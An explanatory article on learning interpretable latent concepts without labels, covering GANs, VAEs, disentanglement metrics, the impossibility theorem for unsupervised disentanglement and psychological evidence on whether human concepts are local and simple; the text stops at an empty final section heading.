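# Learning human-interpretable concepts without labels: spatial locality and perceptual simplicity as inductive biases

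## What does it mean to learn a concept without labels?

Unsupervised disentanglement is a branch of machine learning that tries to discover the separate ways in which data vary, using only the raw data. Ideally, a model trained on unlabelled photographs of faces would represent how far the head turns with one number, the smile with another and hair colour with a third. Most of the research is on images because people can check the results by eye.

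Machine learning researchers call such a note a label. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, give three reasons for doing without labels: humans learn such distinctions without them, annotation is expensive, and annotators can be inconsistent or leave out whatever they find hard to identify. However, unlabelled images don't indicate which distinctions a person would care about. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, give the example of whether an image has an odd or an even number of red pixels, a well-defined property that almost nobody wants to know. A method without labels therefore needs another basis for favouring head pose over red-pixel parity.

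An inductive bias is a preference, built into a model, a training objective or a dataset, for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) proposed two for images. Spatial locality favours variations that stay within one part of the picture, and perceptual simplicity favours variations that are basic and easy to recognise. Judging whether this works requires knowing what the models are, what counts as success and how it is measured.

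### Latent codes, generators and traversals

A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. Most combinations of those numbers look like static, so a model of faces can describe an image with a far shorter list. This list is called the latent code, and each number in it is a latent dimension. In the face model of Zhu and colleagues, the code has 25 dimensions. A neural network called the generator turns the code into an image, with some random noise added for fine detail.

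To find out what a dimension does, researchers make a latent traversal. They pick a code, hold 24 of its numbers fixed, increase the remaining one in steps, and generate an image at each step. If the images show the same woman with a gradually broader smile, while her hair, pose and background stay the same, the dimension corresponds to what a person would call "smile". If her head also turns and the lighting changes, the dimension mixes several concepts and has no good name.

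### How the models learn

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks in competition. The generator G maps random noise z to an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the dataset and not from G. Training alternates between them: a step or more that makes D better at telling real images from generated ones, then a step that makes G's images harder to tell apart. In symbols, the two play the game

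min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image and E stands for an average. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. In the ideal case the game ends when the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and D outputs one half for everything. Nothing in this game restricts how G uses its noise, so a GAN can produce excellent faces while every single input number alters pose, hair and lighting at once.

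InfoGAN, the model of Chen and colleagues, splits the generator's input into a latent code c and leftover noise z, and rewards the generator for making c recoverable from the image x. The reward is based on the mutual information between c and x, which measures how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the code. Computing this exactly requires the probability of each code given an image, so the model includes an auxiliary network, the recogniser Q, to estimate it. The average of log Q(c|x), plus a constant, is a lower bound on the mutual information, and training raises this bound. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the bound for a code with ten equally likely values reached its maximum of about 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) early in training. Images from an ordinary GAN with a recogniser attached carried little information about the code. InfoGAN's ten code values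 matched the ten digits with a 5% error rate, although training used no digit labels. On photographs of celebrities, InfoGAN found codes for head pose, glasses, hairstyle and emotion. The evidence for these codes is example images. For two other datasets, of rendered faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues showed the best of five training runs.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, works in the other direction first. As Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, describe it, an encoder network takes a real image and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent dimension. The model draws a code at random from that range, and a generator, here called the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from it. Training maximises

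E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the rebuilt image resembles the original. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It pulls the encoder's output q(z|x) towards a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard bell curve in each dimension, with all dimensions independent. β-VAE, a popular variant, multiplies this second term by a number β greater than 1. This pushes the dimensions towards independence, but it also reduces the information in the code, which makes the reconstructions worse. Kim and Mnih designed FactorVAE to avoid most of this loss of quality by penalising only the statistical dependence among the dimensions.

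### Disentangled representations

The usual definition of a disentangled representation, which goes back to Yoshua Bengio and co-authors in 2013, is informal. In *Disentangled Representation Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) state it as a requirement that single latent variables respond to changes in single factors of variation and stay relatively unaffected by changes in the others. A factor of variation is one way the images in a dataset differ. In a scene with a coloured object in front of a coloured wall, the latent variable for object shape should change when, and only when, the shape changes.

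Papers define disentanglement differently. Kim and Mnih require that a change in one dimension correspond to a change in one factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, require instead that a change in one factor change a single entry of the representation. A code with two identical copies of "smile" meets the first definition but not the second. The same difference appears in the scores below.

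*Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (Do and Tran, 2019) distinguishes three properties that people often conflate, and Zhu and colleagues use the same distinction.

- Informativeness means that a dimension carries information about the image. Do and Tran measure it as the mutual information I(x; zᵢ) between image x and dimension zᵢ.
- Independence means that a dimension shares no information with the rest of the code, or I(zᵢ; all other dimensions) = 0.
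- Interpretability means that a dimension matches a concept y that people have defined. In full form, I(zᵢ; y) = H(zᵢ) = H(y), where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. In other words, anyone who knows the dimension knows the concept, and the reverse.

A code can be informative, independent or interpretable without being all three. A code of random noise has independent dimensions but contains no information about the image. A code with two copies of "smile" is informative but not independent. A code can also be both informative and independent while each of its dimensions blends several concepts, and Locatello and colleagues proved that no unsupervised method can rule this out without inductive biases. This is a problem for InfoGAN and its relatives, which train for informativeness, and for most VAE variants, which train for independence. According to Zhu and colleagues,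 unsupervised methods had rarely used interpretability.

Do and Tran argue that interpretability requires giving the model a set of predefined concepts, which amounts to giving it labels. Zhu and colleagues try to use general facts about human concepts as a partial substitute for the concepts themselves. Even with labels, the concepts can be hard to match because real factors are correlated. In Do and Tran's example, men usually have short hair and often a beard, so independent dimensions cannot match sex, hair length and beard all at once.

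### The datasets

Three collections of images carry much of the evidence on the two biases.

| Dataset | Images | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 black-and-white drawings of flat shapes, 64 × 64 pixels | Shape (3 values), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| 3D Shapes | 480,000 colour renderings of an object in a room, 64 × 64 pixels | Floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) |
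| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces | Unknown; each photograph has 40 yes-or-no attribute labels |

A computer program drew the images in dSprites and 3D Shapes, covering every combination of factor values exactly once. For dSprites, that makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. A researcher can therefore select all dSprites images with the object in the far left column, while everything else varies, or two 3D Shapes images that differ only in wall colour. Because every combination appears once, the factors are also independent, which they seldom are in natural data.

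CelebA has no list of the causes that produced its pixels. Its labels, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses", are annotations added to finished photographs. Lighting varies a great deal but has no label. The dataset also has no pair of photographs showing the same woman under the same lamp with and without a smile. Chen and colleagues observe that no face in it appears in more than one pose.

This difference determines what researchers can measure. According to Locatello and colleagues, all six disentanglement metrics in their large comparison need either a substantial number of true factor values or the full process that generated the images. Both are available for dSprites and 3D Shapes. For data without known factors, Kim and Mnih wrote in 2018 that inspecting latent traversals was the only viable option, but they criticized it as slow and subjective, and a fair comparison needs many traversals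 over many images and training runs. This is partly why the synthetic datasets have remained standard. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025), for instance, still tests its models on dSprites and 3D Shapes.

### The scores

The FactorVAE score, which Kim and Mnih introduced together with the model of that name, rests on a simple idea. If all images in a batch share the same wall colour, then the dimension that encodes wall colour should hardly vary across the batch. In the version of Locatello and colleagues the procedure runs as follows:

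1. Choose a factor at random, fix it to a random value, and draw 64 images in which everything else varies.
2. Encode the images and compute the variance of each latent dimension, divided by its variance over the whole dataset.
3. Note which dimension varied least. This counts as one vote linking that dimension to the chosen factor.
4. After 10,000 votes, assign each dimension to the factor it received most votes for.
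5. On 5,000 fresh batches, count how often this assignment names the right factor.

The result is a percentage, and 100 is perfect. Kim and Mnih wanted it to replace an older score, which they show gave a perfect result to a β-VAE that entirely ignored the orientation of the shapes in dSprites. Details of the newer score differ between papers. For example, *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses batches of 200 images and only 800 votes.

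*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG. For each known factor, one computes how much information each latent dimension carries about it, subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. MIG is the average of these results over all factors and lies between 0 and 1.

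In a toy set of faces, only smile and glasses vary. The variable s is +1 for a smile and −1 for none, and g is +1 for glasses and −1 for none. All four combinations are equally common, so each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. An ideal code sets z₁ = s and z₂ = g. In this code, z₁ carries 1 bit about the smile and z₂ carries 0, so the gap is 1. The same holds for glasses, so MIG = 1.

Now suppose the code is z₁ = s + g and z₂ = s − g. Half the time z₁ is 2 or −2, which determines whether the person smiles. The other half it is 0, which gives no information about the smile. So z₁ carries half a bit about the smile, and by the same reasoning so does z₂. The gap is 0 for both factors, so MIG = 0. The code still preserves all the information, since s = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and g = (z₁ − z₂)/2. MIG penalises it only because the information about each factor is spread across both dimensions instead of being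 concentrated in one.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three measures by Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams. In comparisons of models, the name usually refers to disentanglement alone. To compute it, one trains a predictor for each factor from the latent code and records how heavily the predictor relies on each dimension. A dimension gets 1 if it is used to predict only one factor and 0 if it is used equally for all of them. The disentanglement score is the average over dimensions, weighted by each dimension's overall importance. Completeness measures whether each factor depends on a single dimension.

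Applied to the toy faces, with a third code that contains the smile twice, the three scores come out like this:

| Code | FactorVAE score | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, g | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| s + g, s − g | 50% (chance) | 0 | 0, if the predictors rely on both numbers equally |
| s, g, and s again | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

The duplicate doesn't lower two of the scores but halves the MIG score, which reflects the difference between the two informal definitions. On real models the scores agree more than this suggests. Locatello and colleagues found that MIG and DCI were strongly correlated on a noisy version of dSprites, although the strength of agreement between metrics varied by dataset. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) is more critical and concludes that existing metrics can give low scores to disentangled codes and high scores to entangled ones. In *Measuring Disentanglement*,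 Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) likewise complain that little is known about what the metrics measure.

Scores reported under the same metric name are not always comparable either. Chen and colleagues calculated MIG on codes sampled from the encoder's output distribution, while Locatello and colleagues used the distribution's mean. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both versions and finds that, as expected, the sampling noise lowers the score.

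MIG and DCI can miss flaws in a representation when calculated on CelebA with the 40 attributes in place of true factors. As Do and Tran point out, a dimension can match a label perfectly and still contain information that no label covers. For example, a "smile" dimension that also brightens the left side of the face would score no lower for it.

For photographs, researchers therefore use measures that don't require known factors. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, they pass a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, a network already trained to classify photographs, and summarise the network's internal features for each set by their mean and covariance. FID is the distance between the two summaries, so lower is better. Because it measures only image quality, a generator with badly tangled latent dimensions can still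 have an excellent FID. Zhu and colleagues therefore report it for faces alongside two measures of how images change as one moves through the latent space, Perceptual Path Length and their own Traversal Perceptual Length.

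## Why is statistical independence not enough?

The factors in 3D Shapes, such as wall colour and floor colour, are statistically independent, but many other sets of latent dimensions also have independent members. Some of these sets include dimensions that blend the two colours, so a model can find independent dimensions that don't match human concepts.

### Rotating the latents

Suppose a generator draws pictures of a room from two latent dimensions. The number a sets the wall colour on a scale from blue (low) to red (high), and b sets the floor colour on the same scale. Each follows a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two are independent. Now define two new latents:

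u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2.

This rotates the latent axes by 45 degrees. Sums and differences of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, and each new latent has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. Rotation also leaves the joint density unchanged, since the density of a and b is proportional to exp(−(a² + b²)/2) and depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of many codes is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

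The rotation loses no information, since a = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2. A second generator can therefore take u and v, compute a and b, and pass them to the first generator. It produces the same pictures with the same probabilities, but its latent traversals look quite different, and neither dimension has a simple name. Raising u by 1 raises both a and b by about 0.71, so the wall and the floor both become redder. Raising v by 1 makes the floor redder and the wall bluer.

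The training objectives in the previous section don't favour either generator. A GAN's discriminator receives the same images from both. The mutual information between code and image, which InfoGAN rewards, is the same for both because one can convert between the two codes without loss. Kim and Mnih's penalty on dependence is zero in both cases. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that if the latents are Gaussian, no criterion that depends only on their distribution can detect a rotation.

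For the toy faces with a smile variable s and a glasses variable g, a test for independence would reject the blended code (s + g, s − g). Its dimensions are dependent, since s − g must be 0 whenever s + g is 2 or −2. This example therefore doesn't show whether the problem extends beyond the bell curve.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that it is not. Their Theorem 1 concerns any latent code z with at least two dimensions and a density of the form p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d). In other words, the dimensions are continuous and independent, but their distributions can have any shape. For every such z there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the latent space to itself with two properties:

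- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, so its dimensions are independent as well.
- The derivative ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere for every i and j, so a nudge to any one of the old dimensions changes all the new ones.

The proof constructs f by making a detour through the Gaussian case:

1. Replace each latent value with its percentile, which gives every dimension a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
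2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of the standard bell curve. The codes now form a round cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud so that every new dimension contains some of every old one.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution of each dimension.

Only step 3 mixes the dimensions, since the other steps treat each one separately. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, and each gives a different f.

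For example, let wall and floor colour be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and take a room with wall 0.9 and floor 0.5. The corresponding points on the bell curve are 1.28 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and −0.91, and converting back to percentiles gives a new code of 0.82 and 0.18. If only the wall changes, from 0.9 to 0.1, both numbers in the code change, to 0.18 and 0.82. Over all possible rooms, however, the two new numbers are also independent and uniform. The conversion to the bell curve is needed because rotating the uniform square directly produces a diamond, whose coordinates are dependent.

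The theorem has precedents in independent component analysis, which tries to recover separate signals from mixtures, such as two voices from two microphones. When each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, independence is enough to separate them, provided the voices are not Gaussian. This guarantee no longer holds when the mixing can be nonlinear, and a neural network can represent nonlinear maps such as f. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their result will not surprise specialists in that field. They say the main novelty is that they explicitly construct two latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other.

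### What the theorem rules out

Suppose a method receives only images and returns a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the true factors z. Another generative process, with factors f(z), produces the same images with the same probabilities. If the images had come from that process, the method would have returned the same code, which would have been entangled with respect to f(z). So no method that uses only images can succeed for every possible generative process. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2020) points out that this problem remains even with infinitely many images.

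The theorem is about arbitrary processes, so it doesn't imply that a method must fail on 3D Shapes or on faces. The images people care about may have structure that a method can exploit. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use labels or other information beyond the images, and it doesn't cover dependent factors, although its authors expect a similar result to hold for them.

It doesn't cover discrete factors either, such as the ten wall colours in 3D Shapes, but we can scramble those similarly. We can number the wall colours and the floor colours from 0 to 9, call the two numbers a and b, and replace them with the last digits of a + b and a + 2b. If all colour pairs are equally common, the new numbers are also independent and uniform, and we can recover a and b from them, but changing the wall colour always changes both new numbers.

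A method therefore needs an inductive bias in the model, and Locatello and colleagues stress that the dataset has to suit that bias, so that the solutions the model tends to learn match the true factors. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) challenges the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but its guarantee relies on an added assumption about the generator.

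### An experiment with 12,000 models

Existing methods could still work in practice if their architecture or training happened to favour the right solutions. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, all with the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions. They used six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, that encourage independent latent dimensions in various ways. For each kind, they chose six values of the hyperparameter that controls how strongly it does this. They trained every setting with 50 random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, such as the network's initial weights. They repeated this on seven datasets: dSprites, three variants of it with random colours or backgrounds, 3D Shapes, a set of car images and a set of toy images.

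As the methods intended, stronger regularisation generally made the dimensions of codes sampled from the encoder less correlated. But researchers usually use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and the dimensions of the mean generally became more correlated. The clear exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose objective directly penalises correlation in the mean.

Disentanglement scores depended less on the method than one might expect. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A good run with a poor setting often beat a bad run with a good one. The averages hide a wide range, from 1% for one score on the car images to 89% for the same score on a dSprites variant with backgrounds from Munch's *The Scream*. For the two datasets and three scores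 introduced earlier, the explained variance was:

| Dataset | What one knows about the model | FactorVAE score | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Method | 47% | 26% | 41% |
| dSprites | Method and strength | 54% | 72% | 77% |
| 3D Shapes | Method | 14% | 20% | 21% |
| 3D Shapes | Method and strength | 53% | 59% | 78% |

On both datasets, nearly half of the variance in the FactorVAE score came from the random seed. If each method is run only a few times, a new method can therefore score considerably higher by chance, without disentangling better.

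The variation between runs would be less of a problem if people could identify the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues checked whether quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error, predicted the disentanglement scores, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing the best setting on a labelled dataset and reusing it elsewhere. In 10,000 trials, they compared a setting chosen this way with a randomly selected model. On the same dataset and score, but with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time. On a different dataset, this fell to 59.3%. When both the dataset and the score changed, it was 54.9%, only slightly better than chance.

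They also did not find that classifiers reliably learned the factors from fewer examples when disentanglement scores were higher. They advise caution about this negative result because the models did not reliably disentangle the factors.

The study has limits, most of which the paper lists. It covers only VAEs with one convolutional architecture, varies a single hyperparameter per method and relies heavily on synthetic images. It therefore provides little evidence about GANs, and it didn't test a preference for local or simple changes. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, adds a dataset with real images of a robotic arm, bringing the total to more than 14,000 models, and reaches the same conclusions.

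### Choosing models by agreement

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a way to choose models without labels. They assume that disentangled codes from different runs resemble each other, while entangled ones differ. In the coloured room, two disentangled models would both have a wall dimension and a floor dimension, but two entangled ones might have rotated the axes by 20 and 65 degrees. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), trains the same model with several seeds and compares the resulting codes in pairs. A model scores highly if each of its informative dimensions closely matches exactly one dimension in each of the other models, regardless of order or sign.

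Duan and colleagues tested their label-free score, UDR, partly on models that Locatello and colleagues had released. The rank correlation between UDR and four label-based scores averaged 0.54, or 0.60 when they compared models across all settings. The label-based scores' correlation with each other averaged 0.67, so UDR agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. This weakens the claim that nobody can tell good runs from bad ones without labels.

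However, UDR works only if training already favours one coordinate system. If every run learned the same blend of wall and floor colour, their representations would match and UDR would rank them highly. Duan and colleagues argue that VAEs do tend to converge on a particular disentangled code because of how they are implemented, but warn that this may not hold for other models. UDR also can't recognise a single good model among bad ones, and it often gives higher scores to models that leave out some of the factors. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) still describes model selection as notoriously difficult, and uses UDR to choose settings for finding concepts in language models.

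### A similar problem in language models

Many attempts to find concepts in language models use a sparse autoencoder, which describes the model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In one example, from the language model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared just 30% of their features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Together, these unstable features occupied a similar region of the activation space each time, but along different axes. Removing them had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, so the instability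 did limited practical damage in this case.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a related difficulty in two other language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features tracked only one of these concepts, so the difficulty is not simply the rotation problem. But capturing a concept generally took about ten features, and artificially raising the main feature for one concept often changed other concepts too. On average, the intended change was smaller than the unintended changes combined. Simple classifiers trained with labels identified the concepts better than the autoencoders did, unless the concepts were almost perfectly correlated. The autoencoder's design also made a significant difference, as one would expect if success without labels depends on inductive biases.

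### Breaking the tie

A useful bias has to distinguish between coordinate systems that explain the images equally well. The latents can have the same distribution in all of these systems, so Zheng and colleagues look at how each latent affects the observations. In the coloured room, a changes only wall pixels and b changes only floor pixels, while u and v each change both. A preference for latents that affect fewer pixels therefore selects a and b.

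The bias that breaks the tie must also favour the dimensions that people prefer. A preference for dimensions that affect as many pixels as possible would break the tie just as decisively, but in favour of u and v. Sometimes counting pixels doesn't help. Duan and colleagues note that people intuitively describe colour by hue and saturation, but amounts of red, green and blue are an equally valid description. Both descriptions of the wall's colour involve the same pixels, so choosing between them requires a bias that reflects how people see colour.

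## Why expect human concepts to be local and simple?

In the coloured room, a preference for changing few pixels selects wall colour and floor colour. To expect the same in other images, one needs a reason to think that human concepts are generally like this. Zhu and colleagues offer one, which can be set out in five steps:

1. People share some general habits in forming concepts, even if they disagree about particular concepts.
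2. One habit concerns place. When a concept changes in an image, people can usually say where the change is.
3. Another concerns simplicity. The change is usually basic and easy to recognise.
4. A model can follow these habits as preferences, although nobody has told it about any particular concept.
5. Among codes that describe the images equally well, a model with these preferences will therefore tend to find the ones that people understand.

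Zhu and colleagues use a fringe as their example. A latent dimension for it should change the upper part of the face and leave the background unchanged. The model doesn't need a definition of a fringe, only a bias against dimensions that change the hair and the background together. They present this bias as a heuristic and regard an exact match with human concepts as unrealistic.

Step 1 is plausible. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that groups on different continents, with different languages, have formed similar concepts of water. But concepts also change. For a time, Greek astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus. Cultures may also agree about water because it flows and freezes everywhere, rather than because people share mental habits. A model can still use a regularity that comes from the world rather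 than the mind, but only on images that contain it.

Step 4 is mostly engineering. Zhu and colleagues restrict the region each dimension can alter and reward changes that a recogniser can easily identify. That leaves steps 2 and 3, and the inference from them to the conclusion.

### The converse problem

Zhu and colleagues state their two hypotheses in opposite directions. Their locality hypothesis is that a representation is usually interpretable if people can consistently tell where its variations are. Their simplicity hypothesis instead goes from interpretable codes to simple variations. The direction matters because interpretable factors could tend to be local even if most local factors were not interpretable.

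Training selects for locality and simplicity, not interpretability, so the method needs local, simple dimensions to tend to be ones people can interpret. Familiar examples such as the fringe don't establish this. They are concepts people already have that are also local, so they don't show how many meaningless dimensions are local too.

A preference for local dimensions helps more when fewer meaningless dimensions are local. Suppose a model can choose from 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 mean something to people. Of these 100, 80 are local, but so are 990 of the other 9,900. A model that picks a local dimension at random finds a meaningful one 80 times out of 1,070, or 7.5% of the time. This is much better than the 1% it would get without the preference, but the model still usually fails. If only 99 of the meaningless dimensions were local, it would succeed about 45% of the time, even with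 the same 80 meaningful local dimensions.

A dimension can be local but meaningless, such as one that darkens a patch of skin covering half the nose and some of the cheek. A more serious problem is that a local dimension can mix several concepts that affect the same region. Suppose one dimension broadens a smile while reddening the lips, and another broadens the smile while making the lips paler. Both affect only the mouth, so locality gives no reason to replace them with separate dimensions for smile and lipstick. In 3D Shapes, the colour, shape and scale of the object all change roughly the same part of the picture, so locality can separate them from wall colour but not from each other.

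### Seeing in parts

Psychology offers some support for step 2. In *Parts of recognition*, Hoffman and Richards (1984) propose that the visual system divides shapes into parts to recognise them. This would be useful because people rarely see a whole object at once, and because objects such as hands change their overall shape while their parts stay much the same.

Hoffman and Richards base their rule for finding parts on geometry. When two solid shapes penetrate each other, their surfaces almost always meet in a concave crease, as where a candle enters a cake. The visual system can therefore treat such creases as boundaries between parts. On a smooth outline, the boundaries are the points where it bends inwards most sharply. These points are minima of curvature, so Hoffman and Richards call this the minima rule. It divides a face in profile into a forehead, nose, upper lip, lower lip and chin.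 They note that parts found this way are often easy to name, which is what we would expect if local regions correspond to concepts.

Their evidence is mostly visual demonstrations. In the well-known drawing that looks like either a goblet or two faces, the same line divides into different parts depending on which side viewers see as the object. The rule predicts this, because an inward bend on one side is an outward bend on the other. Later work added experiments, and Singh and Hoffman (2001), in *Part-Based Representations of Visual Shape and Implications for Visual Cognition*, review evidence that people compute parts rapidly and early in visual processing.

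This work also shows that a preference for small regions is not enough to identify human parts, which have particular boundaries. Hoffman and Richards observe that any piece of a surface is a part in a trivial sense, and that dividing the face into eye-cheek, nose-chin and mouth-ear pieces would be of little use for recognition. The minima rule supplies points on an outline but does not determine how to join them. Five experiments by Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman supported the idea that people prefer the shortest cuts, other things being equal.

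In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) studied concepts rather than shapes. They analysed lists of attributes that people had written for categories at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. After judges corrected the lists, parts made up 20% of the attributes at the general level, 64% at the middle level and 60% at the specific level. Parts also distinguished middle-level categories from one another better than other attributes did.

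However, a dataset of faces or chairs contains members of a single category, so the differences that matter are those within the category. For these, the result reverses. Tversky and Hemenway asked about ten kinds of chair and found that the typical part belonged to 5.5 of them, while the typical attribute of any other sort belonged to only 3. For ten kinds of bird, the numbers were 10 and 2. The birds all have wings and a beak, and they differ in other attributes.

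This counts against locality less than it may seem to. Many of the other attributes, such as the taste of an apple, are not visible. A part can also vary while being present in every image, as the mouth does between smiling and unsmiling faces. For plants and animals, 34% of the parts that people listed at the specific level came with a description, as in "red petals", compared with 10% at the middle level. But Tversky and Hemenway's results don't support a general rule that people distinguish similar things by looking at one part.

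Algorithms can also learn parts without labels. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates each image as a weighted sum of basic images, and doesn't allow negative pixel values or weights. Since nothing can be subtracted, one basic image can't cancel out part of another. On aligned photographs of faces, the algorithm tends to produce basic images that resemble eyes, noses and mouths. Principal component analysis, which allows subtraction, produces ghostly whole faces from the same photographs. The parts therefore depend on the added restriction, which happens to suit these images.

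### Recognising whole faces

Among natural images, Zhu and colleagues test their method mainly on faces, which are also the best-known exception to part-based recognition. In *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, Tanaka and Farah (1993) tested whether people store a face as a list of parts or "holistically", without dividing it into parts.

In each of three experiments, 20 students learned names for six faces and six comparison objects. They then chose between two pictures, which showed either a part alone (for example, "Which is Larry's nose?") or complete faces that differed only in the nose ("Which is Larry?"). Since the rest of the face could not help them choose, students who stored the nose separately should have recognised it about as well alone as in a complete face.

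| Experiment | What students had learned | Correct, part alone | Correct, whole object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal faces | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | Scrambled faces | 71% | 64% |
| 2 | Upright faces | 65% | 74% |
| 2 | Upside-down faces | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | Faces | 65% | 77% |
| 3 | Houses | 81% | 79% |

Seeing the whole helped only with normal, upright faces. Tanaka and Farah conclude that people rely more on holistic representations to recognise faces than to recognise other objects. They don't rule out that people also represent the parts, and the students did recognise isolated noses more often than the 50% expected from guessing. In a later review, Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) agree that face perception is holistic, but doubt that it works through a single, unified template.

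The experiments don't refute step 2, because they concern recognising a person. Someone can identify Larry holistically and still notice that the smile is in his mouth. But the experiments show that a small change in pixels can have an effect that depends on the rest of the image. Each pair of complete faces differed in only one feature, yet the students judged that feature more accurately when they could see the others. A method that measures how local a change is in the image therefore can't assume that the change is equally local in perception.

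### Factors without a fixed place

Lighting, head pose, age and gender are more direct exceptions, since all four are ordinary concepts and none is local. Lighting affects shadows and highlights throughout a photograph. Turning the head moves every feature. Age alters skin, hair and the shape of the face, and the differences people use to judge gender are similarly widespread. In the face models of Zhu and colleagues, the regions for turning the head sideways and for tilting it cover most of the main area of the image. A method can accommodate such factors by allowing large regions, but locality then does little to help find them.

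A change in position is local in any one image but not across a dataset. If a heart in dSprites moves one step to the right, only pixels near the heart change, but which pixels those are depends on where the heart is. Over the whole dataset, the dimension for horizontal position therefore alters nearly the entire frame. Scale and orientation have the same problem because the pixels they affect also depend on the object's location. Zhu and colleagues accept that the locality assumption fails on dSprites and leave the restriction out of their main model for that dataset.

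Step 2 can rule out blended dimensions only if a concept's location means something narrow, such as a limited region that stays the same from image to image, and in this form it has many exceptions. A looser meaning would cover these changes, since people can say that the lighting changes everywhere and that the rotation happens wherever the heart is. But if "everywhere" counts as a place, the blended dimensions of the coloured room also qualify, because they change the wall and the floor. Using "wherever the heart is" as a location would require a model that first finds the heart.

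### What makes a change simple?

The intuition behind step 3 is that changing the wall colour is one change, while making the wall redder and the floor bluer is two. This depends on treating wall colour and floor colour as the basic units. Algebra alone doesn't justify that choice, because wall colour can be written as a blend of the rotated latents u and v, just as u and v can be written as blends of the two colours. If wall colour is simpler, the reason must lie in how people see or in how the room produces an image.

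The same difficulty affects evidence that people prefer simple concepts. In 2000, the psychologist Jacob Feldman reported experiments in which people found a category harder to learn when its shortest logical rule was longer. This supports a link between simplicity and human concepts, but the rules combined features the experimenter had already chosen, such as shape and colour. Such experiments can show that "red" is easier to learn than "red or square but not both". They don't explain why red is a feature in the first place, which matters here because an unsupervised model has to discover the features.

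Interpretable changes are not always basic either. In the examples of Zhu and colleagues, changes that are easy to recognise are usually also basic. People recognise ageing at a glance, however, even though it combines wrinkles, grey hair and changes in the shape of the face. A strong preference for basic changes might divide age into several dimensions. Whether that is an improvement depends on what one wants to know about the photographs.

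A pattern can also be simple for the network without being meaningful to people. For example, a recogniser may easily detect a faint pattern of pixels that no person would notice. Zhu and colleagues warn that the assumption of simplicity may not hold for every dataset or concept, and suggest that methods that use labels may be preferable where it fails.

### Two descriptions of colour

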